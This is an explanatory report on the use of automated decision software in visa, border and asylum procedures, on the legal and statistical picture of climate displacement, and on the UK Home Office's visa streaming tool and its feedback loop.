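# Automated decisions in border control and asylum as climate displacement grows

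## How border and asylum decisions are made, and where software enters

States use border control to decide which foreigners may enter, and asylum procedures to decide which may stay because sending them away would put them in danger. Officials long made these decisions using only paper files and interviews. Many governments now also use automated decision systems, meaning software that makes, recommends or shapes an official decision about a person, whether or not an officer signs it. These systems score visa applicants, match fingerprints, analyse accents, estimate ages, sort asylum claims into fast and slow procedures, and summarise interviews.

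Governments want these tools partly because caseloads are rising, and climate displacement could raise them further. Climate displacement is forced movement, within a country or across a border, in which weather disasters or slow environmental change play a substantial part. It is unclear how many displaced people will ask another state for entry or protection, but those who do will go through the same series of decisions as other applicants.

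### Who qualifies for protection

The 1951 Refugee Convention, a United Nations treaty, and its 1967 Protocol define a refugee as someone with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted" because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Poverty or general violence, however severe, does not make someone a refugee unless the harm they fear is persecution for one of those five reasons.

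EU law also gives subsidiary protection to people who fall outside the refugee definition but face a real risk of serious harm at home: execution, torture or inhuman treatment, or a serious threat to a civilian's life from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict. Some countries also grant a humanitarian status under national law.

Non-refoulement, the legal ban on returning a person to a place where they face persecution or other serious harm, underlies these statuses. In *Artificial intelligence and migration*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Honkonen (2025) points out that the ban can apply even to someone who never asked for asylum.

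Documents seldom settle whether a person qualifies for asylum, so much depends on the credibility assessment, the judgement of whether the applicant's account is believable. Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen, in *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*, describe a Venezuelan man who testified that two police officers had kidnapped and assaulted him. The judge refused asylum, partly because he did not believe that both officers had climbed onto a single motorcycle with their victim. The judge also held that the officers had acted on a personal grudge, so the man could have lost even if the judge had believed his account.

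### One person's path through the system

A person from Somalia who wants to reach Europe first applies for a visa, and software may sort the application before an officer opens it. Canada and the Netherlands already sort visa applications this way, according to Lawyers Weekly's *The life-changing risks of AI replacing human reasoning*. Travellers who don't need a visa face a similar check under ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme. *Addressing Algorithmic Errors in Data-Driven Border Control Procedures* (Forti, 2024) describes this check as comparing each applicant with a set of risk indicators.

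A visa does not guarantee entry. At the border, software compares the teacher's face and fingerprints with stored records. The EU's Entry/Exit System logs where and when she crosses and calculates how long she may stay. A few projects have also tried software that its makers present as lie detection.

She then asks for asylum, and an official registers her. Her fingerprints go into Eurodac, an EU database that shows whether she has already applied in another member state. If she has no papers, the authority may also use software to transliterate her name, read data from her phone or estimate her age.

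Next, in the asylum interview, a caseworker asks what happened to her and what she fears. Speech-to-text and machine translation tools can produce the record, and Germany uses dialect recognition to check where a speaker comes from. The caseworker compares her account with reports on conditions in Somalia and grants or refuses protection. The United Kingdom has tried supporting this step with tools that summarise interview transcripts and country information.

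If asylum is refused, the teacher can appeal. In 2025, EU law required a court or tribunal to examine both the facts and the law afresh, according to *Data analysis of decisions on asylum applications and recognition rates* (2026) by the EU's asylum agency, EUAA. The judge encounters software mainly through its output in the case file, as a dialect report or a machine translation. Chatbots such as AsyLex in Switzerland help applicants find legal information.

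If she loses the appeal, the state may order her to leave, and may detain her if officials expect her to disappear before she can be removed. Predictive software can estimate how likely she is to do so. Honkonen's committee wants states not to use such estimates to justify detention.

Errors made at one stage carry over into later ones. Forti lists misspelt names, faulty transliteration and wrong birth certificates among the long-standing defects of EU border databases. If a clerk mistypes the teacher's date of birth at registration, a caseworker may later treat the discrepancy as a reason to doubt her credibility.

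### Automation, support and triage

The Council of Europe committee also asked that AI "support – not replace" human decision making, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Under full automation, no officer looks at the case, as when a system approves a travel permit because nothing triggered an alert. Under decision support, the software supplies a score, a summary or a recommendation, and an officer formally makes the decision. Triage sorts cases into queues or procedures that receive different amounts of scrutiny, which can determine the outcome even if the system doesn't recommend one.

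A hypothetical visa office receives 1,000 applications of equal merit. Software places 800 in a green queue, where officers spend five minutes on each and refuse 3%. It places the other 200 in a red queue, where officers spend an hour on each, ask for more papers and refuse 30%, because an hour's search will find a gap in almost anyone's finances. An officer signs every decision, but applicants in the red queue are ten times as likely to be refused, solely because of how the software sorted them. If the office then trains the next version of the software on those refusals, the original sorting will look accurate. Forti calls this a feedback loop.

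The EU now has its own triage rule for asylum, based on the recognition rate, which is the share of decided claims from a group that end in protection. Since 12 June 2026, member states must put applicants into an accelerated procedure if their nationality has an EU-wide rate of 20% or lower at first instance. *Asylum statistics and the need for protection in Europe* (2026), from ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations, reports that the first list named 118 countries, whose nationals made up 55% of applicants in 2025. When the accelerated procedure takes place at the border, the authorities can detain applicants or restrict their movement while their claims are still undecided. These applicants also have less time to find a lawyer and gather evidence.

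Recognition rates depend on what counts as protection. For 2025, ECRE puts the EU's first-instance rate at 29% counting only refugee status and subsidiary protection, and at 39% when national humanitarian statuses are included.

### False alarms and base rates

Software that flags people can produce false positives, where it wrongly flags someone, such as an honest traveller marked as deceptive, and false negatives, where it misses someone it should have flagged. How far an officer should trust a flag depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people tested who should be flagged.

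A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for software that flags 90% of travellers who lie about their plans and 10% of those who are honest, but how often its flags are right depends on how many travellers are lying. If 1,000 of 100,000 travellers are lying, the software flags 900 liars and 9,900 honest people, so eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, and 100 liars still get through. If 30,000 are lying, it flags 27,000 liars and 7,000 honest people, and about four in five flags are right.

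The consequences of an error also vary. A traveller wrongly flagged at an airport may be questioned for an hour, but an asylum seeker can be sent back to persecution if a flag leads an officer to disbelieve a true account.

### Why asylum has no answer key

That arithmetic depends on someone eventually finding out who was lying. For visas this is partly possible, because exit records show whether a visitor left on time, but no record can show what a refused applicant would have done. In asylum even this partial check is mostly missing, because the decision is a forecast of what would happen to a person after return. People granted protection are not returned, and authorities rarely record what happens to those who are refused and removed.

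Developers tend to measure their models against past decisions. *Refugee status determination* (2023) reports that text-analysis models have reached 70 to 90% accuracy across several legal fields, including refugee status, and that some studies predicted outcomes from the judge's identity alone. Accuracy here means agreement with officials' decisions, so a model that predicts refusals from the judge's name can score well without any information about persecution.

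Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) had the same difficulty with more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions in *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical*. Their predictive models often relied on context and procedure rather than on the legal grounds of the claim. In Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen argue that there is no "ground truth" to compare a system with, because human decisions are themselves too arbitrary.

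A refused asylum claim has not always been rejected on its merits. Belgium denied international protection to 19,006 people in 2025, but ECRE found that Belgium had rejected only 11,284 of them on the merits. Many of the others already had protection in another EU country or had applied before. Belgium's protection rate is 28% if all refusals are counted and 44% if only decisions on the merits are counted. A model trained on the raw outcomes would treat someone who already has protection in Greece as an example of an unfounded claim.

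Past decisions also become outdated. According to the EUAA, the recognition rate for Syrians dropped from 90% in 2024 to 28% in 2025 and 19% in the first half of 2026, after the Assad government fell and several countries changed their policies. The rate for Haitians rose from 16% in 2021 to 89% in 2025. Even with no fault in its code, a model trained on earlier decisions about either group would have been badly wrong within a few years.

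On appeal, a second decision-maker examines the case again. This can correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful grants, because people who wrongly receive protection do not appeal. Some wrongful refusals also go unreviewed because the applicant may lack a lawyer, miss the deadline or give up. Results vary widely by country. According to ECRE, appeals ended in some form of protection in 82% of decisions in Italy in 2025, 46% in the Netherlands, 25% in Germany and 23% in France. These rates are not a reliable measure of how often caseworkers make mistakes, because the courts, the mix of appellants and the national statuses on offer all differ, and the official statistics leave out rulings that only send a case back for a fresh decision.

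### How far human decisions differ

A fair assessment of the software has to compare it with human officials, whose decisions are highly inconsistent. The classic study, *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), used databases from every level of the US asylum system, including 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. It compared officials who worked in the same place and handled applicants of the same nationality. In one regional office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0% to 68%, depending on the officer. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Outcomes also depended heavily on legal representation and on the judge's gender and previous career.

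The spread has not narrowed since. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a US research group that compiles court records, gives six-year grant rates from 4.8% to 97.1% among judges in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures pool all nationalities, so the comparison is less precise than the 2007 one. TRAC makes it anyway because, if a court assigns cases at random, as the US government claims, each judge with enough cases should see a similar mix of strong and weak ones. Some judges have unusual dockets, for example with many detained applicants, and these will explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of its roughly 90 percentage points.

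A single judge's denial rate can also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 judges who decided cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average. Current policy and the kinds of case they heard may explain some of this rise. Still, it fits the research that Costello surveys in *Who is Recognised as a Refugee?*, which finds that outcomes depend heavily on politics, institutional design and the dispositions of individual officials.

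In Europe, recognition rates for asylum seekers of the same nationality vary widely between countries. For Somalis, the rate in the first half of 2026 was 21% in the Netherlands, 42% in Germany and 98% in Spain. For Syrians, it was 7% in Germany, on about 29,000 decisions, and 90% in Italy. EUAA, which publishes these numbers, warns against automatically treating them as proof of divergent decision-making, because applicants from one country may have different profiles in different destinations, and national case law differs. Barale and colleagues make a related point about Canada, where three of the judges they singled out had refused every claim in the sample. They argue that a gap is unfair only when legitimate legal factors cannot explain it. Both cautions are right, and they make it harder to say how much of the variation better tools should remove.

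### The case for automation

Governments' case for using software starts with delay. The Brussels Times' *EU asylum claims drop 17% as backlogs persist and recognition rates fall* (2026) reports that European authorities had more than 770,000 asylum cases pending in 2026. While they wait, people with good claims lack secure status and are often apart from their families, and the events they must recount grow more distant. EuroMeSCo's policy brief *The use of AI tools in asylum procedures. Quo vadis?* (2025) is mostly critical of these systems but accepts that they can help overburdened authorities process claims more efficiently.

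The other argument for software is consistency. A fixed scoring rule gives the same file the same result in every office, a consistency the Miami court lacked. Despite its warnings, Honkonen's committee accepted that AI may in some cases do better than people alone by reducing the scope for human error. The Verfassungsblog essay goes further and suggests using software to check officials' work. It could alert an officer to an unusual run of refusals, or search a transcript for translation errors before anyone treats them as contradictions.

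The figures on human inconsistency support a good part of this serious argument, but consistency is much easier to achieve than correctness. The three Canadian judges who refused everyone were consistent. Software trained on the pooled decisions of harsh and lenient officials would apply a blend of their habits to every applicant. Outcomes would no longer depend on which official decided the case, but that would give no reason to think the decisions were right.

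Faster first decisions shorten the wait only if appeal bodies can keep up. In 2025 the number of cases pending at first instance fell across the EU and its associated neighbours, while refusals rose by 38% to 519,000. Appeal bodies issued about 191,000 decisions, roughly as many as the year before, and EUAA estimates that their backlog grew by a third, to 382,000 cases.

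## Who climate change displaces, how far they move and what protection they can claim

Whether climate change adds to these backlogs depends on how many of the people it displaces cross a border and whether they can claim legal protection when they arrive. Nobody has a good count of these crossings, partly because it is hard to say which people were displaced by climate change.

### What counts as climate displacement

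Climate displacement only partly overlaps with disaster displacement. The Migration Data Portal, a reference site on migration statistics, describes disaster displacement as flight or evacuation because of disasters triggered by natural hazards. These include earthquakes, which climate change does not cause. Climate displacement covers sudden disasters too, but also slow environmental change, such as a farm drying out over twenty years, which may never involve a disaster.

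Labour migrants move mainly for work and could have stayed. *Tuvalu's national labour migration policy ten years on* (Bedford, 2026) reports that 285 people from the Pacific state of Tuvalu held long-term jobs in Australia under a labour scheme in April 2026, mostly in meat processing. Their wages may help their families cope with a rising sea, but that does not make the workers displaced. In planned relocation, an authority moves a community to a safer site. *Countdown to 2030* (2025), from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC) in Geneva, treats this as displacement only when it is involuntary.

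None of these definitions requires proof that greenhouse gases caused a particular storm. In Dialogue Earth's *Leaving home when home is no longer home*, Alice Baillat of IDMC calls climate change a "risk amplifier" that can make floods and storms more frequent and intense but does not cause every one.

It can be hard to classify someone as displaced by climate change. Suppose a farmer leaves his district after the rains fail for a third year running, and armed groups have been taking a share of whatever he harvests. He meets one definition on the Migration Data Portal, which requires only that environmental damage be "a major cause", not necessarily the sole one. But in a wet year he could have given the armed groups their share and still fed his family, and if they had taken nothing he might have stored enough grain to get through a dry year. If removing either cause would have kept him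 at home, there is no way to attribute a percentage of his departure to the climate. And if he finds work on a building site in the capital, a survey may well record him as a labour migrant.

Displaced people at the US-Mexico border have given accounts like his. For *Danger by Design* (2025), the International Refugee Assistance Project (IRAP), a legal aid organisation, interviewed 26 of them, from 12 countries. Most named environmental disasters and their aftermath as one factor in their decision to flee. The group was small and reached through an advocacy centre, so the interviews cannot show how common this is among migrants generally, but they do show how the causes mix within one person's story.

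### What the displacement figures count

IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) records 29.9 million disaster displacements in 2025. That is 35% fewer than in 2024, an exceptional year, but 13% above the average for the decade. Conflict and violence led to 32.3 million displacements, about 60% more than the year before. IDMC had never before recorded more displacements from conflict than from disasters.

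Both figures count each movement within a country, so they count someone who flees twice in a year twice and exclude movements across borders. In Mozambique, Cyclone Dikeledi caused 167,000 movements in January 2025, and Cyclone Jude caused another 493,000 in March, in many of the same communities. The figures also include short evacuations. Tsunami alerts in Chile and Japan prompted nearly 1.6 million evacuations, though no large-scale destruction followed. The evacuation of Tehran during a twelve-day war accounted for nearly a third of the year's conflict displacements, and IDMC assumes that everyone went home afterwards.

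IDMC also estimates how many people are still displaced at the end of each year. For disasters, that number reached 13.6 million at the end of 2025, 37% more than a year earlier, even though the number of movements had dropped by a third.

Weather caused 27.2 million of the 29.9 million disaster movements, mostly through storms and floods. Drought caused only 529,000. IDMC attributes part of the recent fall in African drought displacement to reduced reporting, and drought displacement is hard to record because people don't all leave on one day. A farmer displaced by drought might therefore be missing from the data. If he were recorded, he would be counted in either the disaster total or the conflict total, although 42 countries had displacement from both in 2025.

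### Who crosses a border and who cannot leave

"We do not look at cross-border movement," Baillat told Dialogue Earth. No other organisation has a reliable worldwide count of people displaced across borders by climate change. Asylum statistics are little help because they record applicants' nationality but not whether a failed harvest or other climate-related harm made them leave.

Most people who are displaced today travel relatively short distances. In 2026 a UK national security assessment listed migration among the risks of ecosystem collapse, and *The Times* reported that an unpublished version warned of people fleeing to Europe from the Congo basin and from regions fed by Himalayan rivers. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, responds in *Climate and displacement of people* that the evidence behind this is unclear. Many experts say there is not yet evidence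 that climate change will lead to mass movement between continents.

Leaving costs money, so climate change can make the poorest people less likely to emigrate. The economists Cristina Cattaneo and Giovanni Peri compared 115 countries between 1960 and 2000 and found that rising temperatures increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from the poorest ones. A bad harvest gives a family a reason to leave but also less money to do so, and among very poor families the lack of money appears to matter more. In 2022 Hélène Benveniste, Michael Oppenheimer and Marc Fleurbaey included this effect in a model and projected that by 2100 climate change would reduce emigration among people on the lowest incomes by more than 10% in a middling scenario and by up to 35% in a very pessimistic one.

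A farmer who still has goats to sell can pay to leave, while a neighbour who has already eaten his is in greater danger and less likely ever to reach an asylum office. Arrivals at a distant border are therefore a poor measure of climate harm. They could even rise as poor countries grow richer, because more families could afford the trip.

### Where the projections come from

The best-known projection, the World Bank's *Groundswell* (2021), estimates that up to 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050 because of climate change. The figure comes from a model rather than from counts or surveys of migrants. The modellers divided each country into small grid cells and used past population changes to estimate how water supply, crop yields and similar conditions make a place more or less attractive to live in. They then projected each cell's population to 2050 with and without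 the expected climate effects. If a river district would hold a million people without those effects and 900,000 with them, the modellers count the difference of 100,000 as climate migrants.

The World Bank's model simulates movement only within countries, so its results can't be used to estimate how many people will cross borders. It concentrates on slow changes such as water stress, falling crop yields and sea-level rise, and leaves out most of the sudden flight that IDMC records. The figure of 216 million covers six world regions and is the top of the range for a scenario that combines high emissions with unequal development, while the bottom of the range in the most climate-friendly scenario is 44 million. The World Bank stressed that the gap comes largely from assumptions about policy and development.

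IDMC's *Countdown to 2030* estimates that disasters will put 55 million people at risk of internal displacement in any given future year under an optimistic warming scenario, and 100 million under a pessimistic one. These are yearly risks, many of them of short evacuations, so adding them to the World Bank's total or comparing the two makes no sense.

Larger totals have generally come from cruder methods. In the 1990s the British environmentalist Norman Myers predicted that there could be 200 million environmental refugees by the middle of the 21st century. He estimated how many people would live in places exposed to flooding, drought or rising seas, and assumed that much of that population would have to leave. Migration researchers objected that most people exposed to a hazard adapt, move a short way or cannot move at all, and that Myers had not compared his figure with the migration that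 would have happened anyway. The UN Environment Programme's website carried a map with a forecast of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, which the agency took down after the date had passed. Lawyers also objected to the word "refugee" because it implies a legal status that most of these people do not have.

Newer studies use real migration and asylum records, and they disagree about how much the weather matters. Anouch Missirian and Wolfram Schlenker compared asylum applications to the EU from 2000 to 2014, about 350,000 a year, with temperatures in 103 countries of origin. Applications rose when temperatures in a country's maize-growing areas moved away from about 20°C. The two calculated that if everything else stayed constant, warming would add 98,000 applications a year by the end of the century under moderate emissions and 660,000 under very high emissions. In 2021, Sebastian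 Schutte and colleagues found that climate data are weak predictors of asylum applications to the EU, and that violence and repression in the country of origin are much better ones.

The two findings are compatible. Hot growing seasons could increase applications by an amount that is small compared with the effect of wars and coups in any given year. The projection to 2100 is less reliable because it assumes that farms, incomes and governments will respond to heat at the end of the century as they did in the early 2000s, even though other conditions will have changed. An asylum authority can reasonably conclude that climate change may raise its caseload, but it has no sound basis for estimating by how much.

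### Refugee definitions and group recognition

The farmer's failed harvests do not make him a refugee under the 1951 Refugee Convention, which requires persecution by someone for one of five reasons. A drought alone does not meet that requirement, but that changes if people exploit the drought, for example if a government withholds food aid from an ethnic minority.

He has a better argument based on the armed groups, though it may not be enough. If they tax every farmer alike, an officer is likely to call it extortion, a crime not committed for a reason listed in the Refugee Convention. If he refused to pay and they marked him as a government supporter, he would have a claim based on a political opinion they attributed to him. The officer may also ask whether he could live safely in another part of his country.

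Two regional instruments define refugees more broadly. The African refugee convention of 1969 also covers people who flee "events seriously disturbing public order" in all or part of their country. The Cartagena Declaration, which Latin American governments and experts drew up in 1984, uses similar words and adds generalised violence and massive violations of human rights. The declaration is not binding, but many Latin American countries have written its definition into national law. Under either definition, applicants don't need to show that anyone singled them out. Whether a drought alone disturbs public order is open to argument. Armed groups controlling the roads and levying taxes come much closer to the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and the African definition applies even if the disorder is confined to the applicant's district.

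These wider definitions are well suited to group recognition, known in refugee law as prima facie recognition. A state grants protection to members of a defined group without fully examining each case, because conditions in the place they fled make their need for it obvious. If a decision covered his district, the farmer would have to show that he came from there, and the authority would still check for reasons to exclude him, such as involvement in war crimes. He would not have to prove why he left, which is the hardest part of his story to untangle.

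In *The IACtHR's Advisory Opinion on the Climate Emergency* (2025), the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies urges governments in the Americas to use group recognition when climate events or disasters displace people collectively. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, likewise argues in *No Escape* for applying and adapting existing legal tools.

### Teitiota and the two advisory opinions

Someone who fits no refugee definition may still be able to resist removal under human rights law. The leading case concerns Ioane Teitiota, who came from the low-lying Pacific state of Kiribati and was deported by New Zealand in 2015. He argued that rising seas had contaminated the drinking water, ruined crops and crowded people onto so little land that disputes over it turned violent. New Zealand's tribunal and courts found him credible but rejected his claim, and he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee,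 which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

In October 2019 the Committee ruled against him. It accepted that Kiribati could become uninhabitable, but thought the ten to fifteen years he suggested this would take might give the government time, with international help, to protect or relocate its people. It also found that he had not shown that safe water was unobtainable or that he faced a greater danger of violence than his neighbours. Two members dissented, one arguing that the majority had asked him to prove too much about the water supply. The Committee also stated a lasting principle, that the effects of climate change in a person's home country can become severe enough to make sending them back unlawful.

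The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, adopted that principle in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, citing Teitiota as authority. It held that states have non-refoulement obligations where there are substantial grounds for believing that return would create a "real risk of irreparable harm to the right to life". It also named drought, desertification and sea-level rise among the effects that may significantly impair human rights, and said that a state which loses its territory to the sea would not necessarily cease to be a state.

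Lawyers disagree about how much protection this provides. UNSW's *How the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change addresses displacement* (2025) credits Teitiota with establishing a clear line of authority. Völkerrechtsblog's *Climate Displacement in the ICJ's Advisory Opinion* (2025) calls the court's treatment of displacement "limited and peripheral", and an essay on Verfassungsblog points out that non-refoulement received a single paragraph. The court did not resolve the hard questions in Teitiota's case, which were how imminent the danger must be and what evidence an applicant needs.

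The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), an advisory opinion that Chile and Colombia requested, is more practical. It tells states to set up mechanisms for people displaced across borders by climate change, such as humanitarian visas, temporary stay permits, or refugee or similar status that protects them from return. CGRS welcomes this but regrets that the court did not explain how the Refugee Convention or the Cartagena Declaration applies, and calls the silence on Cartagena a significant missed opportunity. A government could comply with the opinion by creating a temporary permit that few people qualify for.

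Neither opinion binds states as a judgment would. A lawyer can cite both in an individual appeal, but the national court will still want evidence about the applicant and their district.

### Tuvalu's visa ballot

Australia's Falepili Union treaty with Tuvalu, signed in 2023, describes climate change as an existential threat to Tuvalu but does not require applicants to prove that it has displaced them. Tuvalu had 10,643 residents at its 2022 census. Each year Australia offers up to 280 Tuvaluans, including family members, visas to live, work and study in Australia permanently. A random ballot decides who may apply.

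Under the rules in the Australian Government's *What is the Falepili Mobility Pathway?*, adult citizens of Tuvalu can register for the ballot for A$25 if they hold a Tuvaluan passport and they, a parent or a grandparent were born in Tuvalu. People who hold another nationality or who acquired citizenship by investment cannot register. Winners do not need a job offer or an English test, there is no upper age limit, and Australia welcomes people with disabilities. Winners then pay A$205 to apply for the visa, and must also pay for flights and housing. The registration and visa fees together equal about three weeks of median consumption in Tuvalu, based on the 2022 spending figure in *The first Falepili Union visa ballot* (Edwards, 2025).

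In the first ballot, in 2025, 8,750 people registered, more than half of all Tuvaluan citizens and about 31 for every place. McAdam (2026), in *Mobility provisions in recent Australia–Pacific bilateral agreements*, disputes headlines that took this as a nation preparing to flee. The paper notes that registration is cheap, that winners can hold the visa without using it, and that there is no empirical evidence that climate change is a significant driver of movement from Tuvalu, though it may form part of people's decisions. McAdam argues that the ballot shows a widespread wish to keep the option of moving open. Later numbers fit that reading. By March 2026 Australia had granted 220 of the first 280 visas, according to Devpolicy Blog's *PEV perseverance pays* (2026). Just over 100 people had moved, according to the Australian High Commission's April announcement, *The Falepili Mobility Pathway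 visa ballot reopens for Tuvaluans* (2026).

Falepili is therefore a migration route for people from a threatened country, who don't have to show that climate is their reason for leaving. Every registrant has an equal chance of selection, so no officer weighs their credibility and no software ranks them. This means that someone in urgent danger has the same odds as someone who wants to study in Brisbane. The arrangement also serves Australia's interests. Edwards calls it a migration-security deal because Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement before entering a security partnership with another state. Either side can withdraw with twelve months' notice. Other researchers whom Edwards cites estimate that, at 280 places a year, even Tuvalu would take 30 to 40 years to empty, so the arrangement would be much harder to copy for a country of 20 million people.

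### Which route would protect the farmer

Whether he can claim protection depends mostly on where he goes. In a neighbouring country that applies the African refugee definition, he has a good claim, and a fairly easy one to make if the government has recognised people from his district as a group. He would have similar prospects in a Latin American country that has adopted the Cartagena definition.

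If he reaches the EU, his failed harvests will do little to help him get protection. He could get refugee status if the armed groups targeted him for a reason the 1951 Convention recognises, or subsidiary protection if the fighting in his district is indiscriminate and severe enough. Taxation at gunpoint, without much fighting, may meet neither test. The principle from Teitiota would help him if he could prove that he would starve on return, but food aid or a safer region of his country would probably defeat the argument. He cannot enter the ballot because he is not Tuvaluan.

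Almost everywhere, then, his strongest claim rests on the armed groups, even if he thinks of himself as a man whose crops failed. If he tells the registration clerk about the rain and a caseworker months later about the gunmen, the caseworker may take the difference as a sign that he invented the second account, even though both are true.

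## Risk scores for visas, travel permits and detention

The farmer whose harvests failed can claim asylum in Europe only once he gets there, and lawful travel usually starts with a visa application. Short-stay visa rules presume that an applicant poses a "migratory risk", according to an essay on Verfassungsblog. The farmer has to prove that he can pay for the trip and that he will go home afterwards, both of which will be hard with no savings and little to return to.

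Many governments use risk scores, which are numbers or categories that rank people by the predicted chance of an unwanted outcome, such as overstaying. Some governments also count a later asylum claim as unwanted, although claiming asylum is lawful. Similar scores influence who may board a plane without a visa and whom the authorities detain or try to remove.

### Two ways to build a score

One method is to write rules from statistics. Analysts count how earlier groups of applicants fared, choose a threshold, and write an instruction based on the result, such as to give extra checks to unmarried men under 30 who apply for tourist visas in a certain city. Anyone with access to the rule can read and dispute it.

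The other method is to train a program on past decisions. The program receives thousands of closed files, each containing an applicant's details and the officer's decision. It gives each detail a weight, combines the weights to predict the officer's decision, and adjusts them to reduce its errors. After many repetitions, it can score a new file. The program can find combinations of details that no analyst would think of, but it may be hard to explain why it scored one person above another.

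Both methods use much the same inputs. Most are details from the application form, such as nationality, age, sex, marital status, occupation, purpose of travel and travel history. Others come from police, border and immigration agency records.

The outcome a risk score is trained to predict matters at least as much as the method used to predict it. Overstay records cover only people who were let in, while records of whether applicants were refused cover everyone who applied but include officers' mistakes.

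### The UK's red, amber and green streams

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" from 2015 until August 2020. ICIBI's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report from the UK's immigration inspectorate, describes an early version as a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions leading to a rating. When someone temporarily deleted a single question, some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber.

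By 2019 the tool was a database that scored each application by adding up points. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) lists the factors that counted: the applicant's nationality, the immigration offences and other "harm" that officials had linked to similar people over the previous twelve months, local risk profiles on matters such as occupation or sponsor, and other details such as age and travel history. The total determined whether an application was rated green (low risk), amber (medium) or red (high).

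According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and the tool automatically rated applications from people with those nationalities red. British equality law generally forbids discrimination by nationality, but it let ministers authorise a "more rigorous examination" of applicants from listed countries, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation.

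The colour then determined how long an officer could spend on the file. In 2017 the daily target in Croydon, south London, was 75 decisions on green visit visas, 35 on amber ones and 25 on red ones. In a working day of seven and a half hours, that left six minutes for a green application and eighteen for a red one.

Going against the rating also took more work. An officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one unless further checks had turned up a problem or there was adverse information. Decisions that matched the colour generally didn't need this approval. The extra reviews were a noticeable burden on stretched staff. In January and February 2017, Croydon had five managers to check more than 3,600 visit visa decisions that went against a red or green rating.

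In those two months, Croydon granted 96% of green visit visa applications, 81% of amber ones and 49% of red ones. A tool that worked well would put weaker applications in the red stream, so the gap does not prove that the ratings influenced officers' decisions. Among settlement applications, officers granted 72% of red ones and 63% of amber ones, so they were not simply following the rating.

Managers' behaviour is better evidence that the streaming rating influenced decisions. When ICIBI inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. The inspectorate warned of confirmation bias, in which officers look for evidence that fits the colour rating and give too little weight to evidence against it. It also feared that the tool was becoming a "de facto decision-making tool". The Home Office strongly rejected this.

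Two years later Bolt, the chief inspector, was confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, and watched one officer grant two of them after checking the evidence. Bolt was less sure that officers assessed each green application on its merits. Croydon granted 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa, and its officers worked with high daily targets and few quality checks. Wrongly granting green applications would not have hurt the applicants, but it would have weakened the case that the tool protected the border.

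Officials had a reasonable defence of the tool. A Home Office spokesperson, quoted by EIN, a British immigration law information service, said it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". A senior manager told Bolt that officers' local knowledge can embed bad practice and produce inconsistent results, while a shared tool gives every caseworker the same evidence about risk. The Home Office also resisted publishing more about the tool in case "unscrupulous parties" exploited the information. When ICIBI released the inspection report, Bolt accepted that this danger was real but still wanted the department to be more open with applicants.

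### How refusals fed back into the list

A nationality could be added to the "suspect" list if officials associated it with many "adverse events", which included overstaying, working illegally and having a visa application refused. The tool made refusal more likely for listed nationalities, and those refusals then counted as evidence for keeping the nationalities on the list.

In this invented example, nationalities A and B each send 1,000 applicants a year, and 5% of those admitted from either country overstay. Officers normally refuse 4% of green applications and 40% of red ones. A nationality goes on the red list if its refusals and overstays in the previous year add up to more than 100. Neither is on the list at first, but in the first year an unusually strict officer handles many of B's files and refuses twice as many people as normal. That officer then leaves.

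| Round | Nationality | Stream | Refused | Admitted | Overstayed | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Green | 40 | 960 | 48 | 88 |
| 1 | B | Green | 80 | 920 | 46 | 126 |
| 2 | A | Green | 40 | 960 | 48 | 88 |
| 2 | B | Red | 400 | 600 | 30 | 430 |
| 3 | A | Green | 40 | 960 | 48 | 88 |
| 3 | B | Red | 400 | 600 | 30 | 430 |

One strict officer puts B on the list, and B would then stay red even if every visitor went home on time, because its 400 refusals alone are four times the threshold. If B had stayed green in the second round, it would have had 88 adverse events, the same number as A.

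Overstays by B's nationals fall from 46 to 30, but only because the office refuses 320 more people, 304 of whom would have left on time. The office could easily mistake this drop for success. These figures assume that the extra refusals fall at random on honest and dishonest applicants. If officers used their extra time to pick out likely overstayers, the share of B's admitted visitors who overstay would drop below 5%, and the office could see that its checks were working. Counting only overstays per admitted visitor would stop the feedback loop in this example, because that rate is 5% for both nationalities in every round.

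The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged this circularity in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that the tool was irrational as well as discriminatory, since it rated some people as high risk largely because it had done so before. *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, from the charity's barristers at Monckton Chambers, adds that applicants of suspect nationalities waited longer and faced more scepticism.

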